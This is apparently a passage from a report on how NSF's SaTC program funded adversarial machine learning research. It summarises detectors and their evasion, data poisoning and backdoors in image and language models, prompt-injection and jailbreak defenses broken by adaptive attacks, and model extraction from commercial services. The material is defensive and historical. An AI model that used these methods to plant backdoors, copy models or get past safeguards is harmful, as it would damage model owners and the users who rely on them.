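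Under SaTC 2.0, NSF is funding a team in West Lafayette, Indiana, the home of Purdue University, to protect people who download shared models. Loading a model turns a stored file back into a working program, and some file formats let an attacker put arbitrary code in that file, so a model can do harm before it makes any prediction. The team plans to restrict what a file can do as it loads and to flag models with suspicious names or structures. It will also build a graph showing which models derive from others, so that users can spot illicit changes.

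Md Tanvir Arafin at George Mason University has a $275,000 award (number 2523805) as part of *SAGE*, a collaborative NSF project with SaTC in its title. The project deals with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies often adapt by training them further on their own data. An ordinary graphics processor would hold the public part of such a model, and a custom chip would run the adapted part securely.

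It is unclear whether SaTC funded Indiana University's $1.18 million award for research on open AI models. Darth Sahara (2026) reported the award in September in *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, but did not name the NSF program. Sagar Samtani leads the project, which will first identify the open models that scientists use most and map their weaknesses. The team will then build tools that help scientists judge the risks, choose safer models and generate patches, and will test the tools on Jetstream2, a cloud service that NSF provides for research. The award is within SaTC 2.0's $1.2 million limit, but the project would also fit Cybersecurity Innovation for Cyberinfrastructure, a separate NSF program for securing scientific computing. The award should therefore not count toward SaTC's total without confirmation.

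### Did the subject's share grow?

The money that SaTC expected to have for new awards each year went down over the decade:

| Solicitation | Expected yearly funding for new awards |
|---|---|
| NSF 14-599 | $71.9 million |
| NSF 16-580 | $68.3 million |
| NSF 19-603 | $53 million, plus $15 million for Frontier awards |
| NSF 25-515 | $60 million |

The last figure is about 17 percent below the first. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third between 2014 and 2024, so the money's buying power fell further. The figures are NSF's expectations, and actual spending can differ, as the $78.2 million portfolio of 2018 suggests. Still, if SaTC's spending on adversarial machine learning grew much over the period, the subject must have taken a larger share of the program.

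NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace*, a chapter of its fiscal 2017 budget request, lists total SaTC spending of $124.7 million in 2015 and a request for $149.75 million in 2017. Nearly all of the increase was for the education directorate, which pays for cybersecurity scholarships among other things, while the computing directorate's part stayed at about $70.5 million.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* reports that research on robustness and safety received about 6 percent of the AI grant money from NSF's computing directorate each year from fiscal 2018 to 2022, with no clear trend. This is the best evidence on the field's share of funding, though it covers more than SaTC. Researchers at the think tank searched for AI grants, drew a random sample of 100 from each year's results, removed those that were not really about AI, and sorted the rest by hand from their titles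 and abstracts.

This is weak evidence against growth in SaTC. The category covered research on models that fail in unfamiliar conditions as well as models under attack, and SaTC's part could have risen while other programs' fell. The samples were also small. If 4 of 100 grants were about robustness in one year and 8 in another, the difference could easily be due to chance. But over the same years the method detected a rise in privacy-preserving machine learning from under 1 percent of the AI money to at least 5 percent, so it would probably have detected a rise that steep in robustness too. A steady share could still have meant more dollars if the directorate's total spending on AI rose.

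The individual grants don't show whether funding grew either. SaTC probably spent more on the subject in 2018 than in 2016 because of the Center, but one Frontier award can dominate a year's total, and these awards also fund work on other subjects. Inside INdiana Business' *IU researchers awarded NSF grants for cybersecurity projects* describes a $9 million SaTC project on protecting data in cloud systems, which would have much the same effect on a total for cloud security grants. The 2022 list includes about ten projects, so the subject was established in the program by then, but there is no matching list from an earlier year to show whether it was growing.

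A useful count would cover every SaTC award by year and classify each by what the researchers planned to do. A keyword search would be quicker but could mislead, because once NSF named adversarial machine learning in its 2019 terms, applicants had a reason to use the phrase for work they might previously have called intrusion detection.

### Cuts and cancellations in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 NSF said it was terminating grants that did not match its priorities, including grants on diversity and on misinformation. This put some SaTC grants at risk because the program had funded misinformation research, such as a project on the 2022 list, led by Yilang Peng, about how images affect whether people believe false claims. NSF did not name adversarial machine learning, but it also did not limit the terminations to the subjects it named.

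The White House then proposed cutting NSF's budget for fiscal 2026 from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected a cut on that scale. SaTC 2.0 stayed open, and in October 2026 the federal grants site still listed NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace* (2024) with $60 million in expected funding and a closing date of January 25, 2027. NSF set that amount in December 2024, before the terminations and before it lost about a third of its staff, so the figure does not reliably indicate how much the program will award.

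## What did the funded research add to the field?

SaTC helped pay for an early detector of adversarial examples, which other researchers soon evaded. It very probably also helped pay for an influential explanation of why such examples exist and for attacks that copied models hosted on commercial services, and these have lasted better. NSF also supported well-known work on finding backdoors and proving robustness, though it is unclear whether that money came from SaTC.

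### How to tell whether SaTC paid for a paper

The best evidence that SaTC funded a paper is an acknowledgement that names a SaTC award. NSF's public access repository also lists the awards behind each paper. A grant holder's name on a paper isn't enough, because many researchers hold several grants at once.

Acknowledgements often leave out the program. The wording the University of Virginia gives for its 2016 grant mentions only NSF and the award number, so readers have to look up the number to identify the program. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) names SaTC as well.

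The award numbers in the repository don't always match those in the papers. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, credits awards CNS-1527939 and CNS-1705042, but its repository record lists only award 1834523. The repository also lists *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, an overview of the field, under four awards, so adding up the papers listed under each award would count it four times.

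Even a clear acknowledgement does not show that the work depended on the grant. Xu and colleagues also had money from Intel and computing credits from Amazon and Microsoft, and they might have done the same research without NSF funding.

### Detecting adversarial examples

Images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to hide changes. A feature squeezing detector removes some of that detail and runs the classifier on both the original and the simplified image. If the two outputs differ a lot, the detector rejects the image.

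One way to squeeze a picture of a handwritten digit is to turn every pixel black or white. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.5. If an attacker raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, squeezing sets it to 0 and the change disappears. Another way is to replace each pixel with the median value of the pixels in a small window around it, which removes isolated specks.

Xu and colleagues tested combinations of squeezers against 11 attacks not designed to evade them. The detector caught 98 percent of successful adversarial examples on digits, 85 percent on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and 86 percent on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). It also rejected 4 to 8 percent of legitimate images. It did worst against one of the oldest and simplest attacks, catching only 21 percent of its successful examples on CIFAR-10. The team suspected that this attack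 makes larger changes, which squeezing does not undo.

The team then tried an adaptive attack on its digit detector. An attacker who knew the defense and could change pixels by any amount succeeded 68 percent of the time, often with pictures that looked plainly wrong. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the success rate fell to 1 percent.

This result did not hold up for long. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion. Rival detectors failed too. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten other detection methods and then broke MagNet, which had beaten feature squeezing on digits.

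Defenses for language models have since had the same trouble. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. One of the 12, DataSentinel, came from a team that included researchers at Penn State and Duke, where SaTC began funding work on prompt injection that same month.

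### Why do adversarial examples exist?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. For example, photographs of cats and dogs may differ in faint textures that people cannot see. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that predicts the label, and an attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a tiny change to the image.

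The paper defines useful and robust features for two classes, with y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is any number f(x) computed from an image x, adjusted so that its average is zero. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose the average is 1. If the attacker can lower it by only 0.4, it is still 0.6 and the feature still helps. If the attacker can lower it by 3, it falls to −2 and the feature points to the wrong class.

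To test whether fragile features are useful on their own, the team built a training set that looks mislabeled. They might slightly alter a picture of a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". A person would still see a dog. They did this to every training image, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
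|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed new label for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. Every dog in that training set had the same wrong label, so a network that relied on a dog's shape would have learned to misclassify real dogs. The new network must have learned a good deal from the faint changes.

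This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile features. The network designs that learned most from the mislabeled images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

The explanation does not cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern, and Ilyas and colleagues agreed that other causes are possible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can exploit the interference.

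SaTC very probably supported the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. They list six NSF awards, and one of them, CNS-1815221, fits the subject and year of MIT's SaTC grant. But the public listing of that grant leaves the award number blank.

Adversarial training, which the MIT group set out to analyze with its grant, has held up much better than the detectors. In a standard test on CIFAR-10, an attacker can change each color value by up to 8 of 255 levels. The MIT group's 2017 model classifies about 44 percent of images correctly under a strong set of such attacks. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised the record to about 75 percent in *MeanSparse* (2024). Bartoldson and colleagues expected progress from larger models and more data to level off near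 90 percent, partly because some altered images no longer look like their original class even to people.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2021), by Fnu Suya and colleagues, was probably funded by SaTC. Its co-author David Evans was an investigator at the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning.

In this attack, the attacker first chooses a faulty target model, then adds poisoned examples that pull the victim's training toward it. Suya and colleagues proved that, for simple models such as linear classifiers, the upper limit on the distance between the trained model and the target shrinks with the square root of the number of poisoned examples, so four times as many examples halve it. They also derived a minimum number of examples any attacker would need to reach a given model, which helps a defender judge how much tampering is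 dangerous. The proofs do not cover deep networks.

Wang and colleagues developed a way to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger, a small patch that makes the model assign almost any image to the attacker's chosen class. For each class, their program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all the other classes to it. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the backdoor's target.

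The program describes a patch by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For each class, the method looks for a patch that makes the network choose that class while keeping the mask small. It then measures how unusual each class's mask size is. Suppose the median size is 60, the median distance from that figure is 10, and one class needs a mask of only 12. The method multiplies 10 by a standard correction of about 1.48 to get 14.8. It then divides the class's distance from the median, 48, by 14.8, which gives an anomaly score of about 3.2. Any class with a small mask and a score above 2 is suspicious.

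In the tests, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. But on a network that recognized 1,283 people, the program also flagged 23 people the attacker had not targeted. The patches it found could be much smaller than the real triggers. For one face recognition network, the mask size was 171, compared with 576 for the trigger, because the network had not learned the trigger exactly.

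Later attackers avoided patches. *WaNet* (2021), by Anh Nguyen and Anh Tran, describes a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the whole image. Neural Cleanse failed to detect it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs will find.

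Planting a backdoor in a language model may also take less poisoned data than people had assumed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the attacker did not need to control a fixed share of the data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the result may not extend to more complicated behavior.

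### Copying a model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested model extraction on services run by Amazon and BigML. They copied linear classifiers and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests on the input. Inputs that took different paths through a tree usually got different confidence scores, which helped the researchers trace its structure.

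The attacks copied two models on Amazon using 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on BigML using 1,150 and 4,013. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. At BigML's prices, 4,013 queries would have cost between 40 cents and about $20. The researchers had trained the target models themselves.

Without the scores, the researchers still made copies that agreed with the originals more than 99 percent of the time, though some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

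Two of the NSF awards that Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge, 1330599 and 1330308, appear to belong to a SaTC Frontier project on cloud security that began in 2013. If so, SaTC supported an early result on attacks against machine learning through a cloud security grant, years before the program's terms mentioned such attacks.

Model extraction is still practical. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that attackers can make a good copy of an image classifier without any of its original training data and without millions of queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Companies now worry more about rivals who train their own models on a chatbot's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with its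 models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Proving robustness

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) applied differential privacy, a technique from privacy research, to image classification. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation on a database so that changing one person's record barely affects the result. The team treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise, a small change to the pixels cannot change the classifier's average scores much.

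Their system, PixelDP, runs a network many times with fresh noise and averages the probability it gives each class. Two numbers, a and b, set the strength of the privacy guarantee (privacy researchers write them ε and δ). If p₁ is the average for the top class and p₂ the average for the runner-up, no change within the chosen size can alter the answer as long as

p₁ > e²ᵃ · p₂ + (1 + eᵃ) · b.

The team used a = 1 and b = 0.05. If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.05, the right side is about 0.56, which is less than 0.95, so the answer is safe. If they are 0.80 and 0.15, the right side is about 1.29, which no probability can exceed, so PixelDP offers no guarantee, even though the answer may be correct and hard to attack. Like randomized smoothing, PixelDP has to estimate the averages from a sample.

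PixelDP was the first system to give such guarantees for a network as large as those used on ImageNet. The noise cut ordinary accuracy from 77.5 to 68.3 percent. For 59 percent of test images, PixelDP gave the right answer and guaranteed it against changes of length up to 0.09. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would alter each color value by less than a twentieth of one brightness level. Certifying an answer took about 300 runs of the network, which made it 42 times slower than a single run.

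On CIFAR-10, PixelDP did about as well as the MIT group's adversarially trained model against attacks that limited the overall size of the change to an image. It did worse against attacks that limited the change to each pixel, the kind the MIT group had used in training. In one such test, PixelDP was 69 percent accurate and the MIT model was 77 percent accurate.

Attackers cannot break a correct proof, so later researchers worked on improving the guarantee. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed from this approach, certified 49 percent of ImageNet images against changes of length 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent by using an image-generating model to remove the added noise before classification.

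It is unclear whether SaTC helped fund PixelDP. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge three NSF awards, two from the division that handles many SaTC grants, but do not name the program.

### People, software and teaching

The Virginia grant supported research by Weilin Xu, first author on the feature squeezing paper, who finished a doctorate in 2019 and joined Intel. The team also released its models, attacks and defenses in a toolkit called EvadeML-Zoo, so other researchers could repeat the tests or try to break the detector.

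Under its grant, MIT promised datasets, code, competitions and teaching materials. Ilyas and colleagues published the altered CIFAR-10 images from their experiments, which fits that promise. The MIT group had already opened a public competition to attack its CIFAR-10 model before the grant began, so its launch cannot be credited to SaTC.

The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning had promised an annual conference. In 2023, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) held its first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which covers much the same subjects, but it is unclear whether SaTC money helped establish it.

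### SaTC among other funders

Some SaTC grants came after the important results they built on. The MIT group published *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, its main paper on adversarial training, in 2017, a year before its SaTC grant began. NSF had supported that paper through a CAREER award from its division for the foundations of computing rather than through SaTC. Xu, Qi and Evans had used evolutionary search to get malicious PDF files past two detectors before NSF gave the University of Virginia a grant to develop the method.

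Grants often work this way, since early results help convince reviewers that a plan is feasible. SaTC therefore deserves more credit for these teams' later work, such as that on fragile features, than for the ideas that first made them known.

Companies have a clear advantage in experiments on large models. Souly and colleagues, who included researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained dozens of language models from scratch to measure the effect of poisoning. A university team would struggle to pay for a similar study with a SaTC 2.0 grant, which is capped at $1.2 million and also has to cover salaries. Academics can still contribute theory and small experiments, and they can publish criticism of companies' products without an employer's approval.

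DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, directed research more closely in its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program, announced in 2019. GARD paid some teams to develop defenses and others to build shared tests for them, including a software platform called Armory. SaTC mostly lets researchers choose their own questions and tests. GARD's design is probably better for finding out whether a defense works, since researchers are often poor at breaking defenses they invented. SaTC's design is better for questions that no agency would think to commission, such as whether a network can learn to recognize dogs from pictures labeled as something else.

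Researchers often draw on several of these funding sources. Ilyas and colleagues had support from Microsoft, Intel, Analog Devices and a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, while Lecuyer and colleagues had money from the Office of Naval Research, Google and Microsoft. They don't state in their papers which funder paid for which part of the work.
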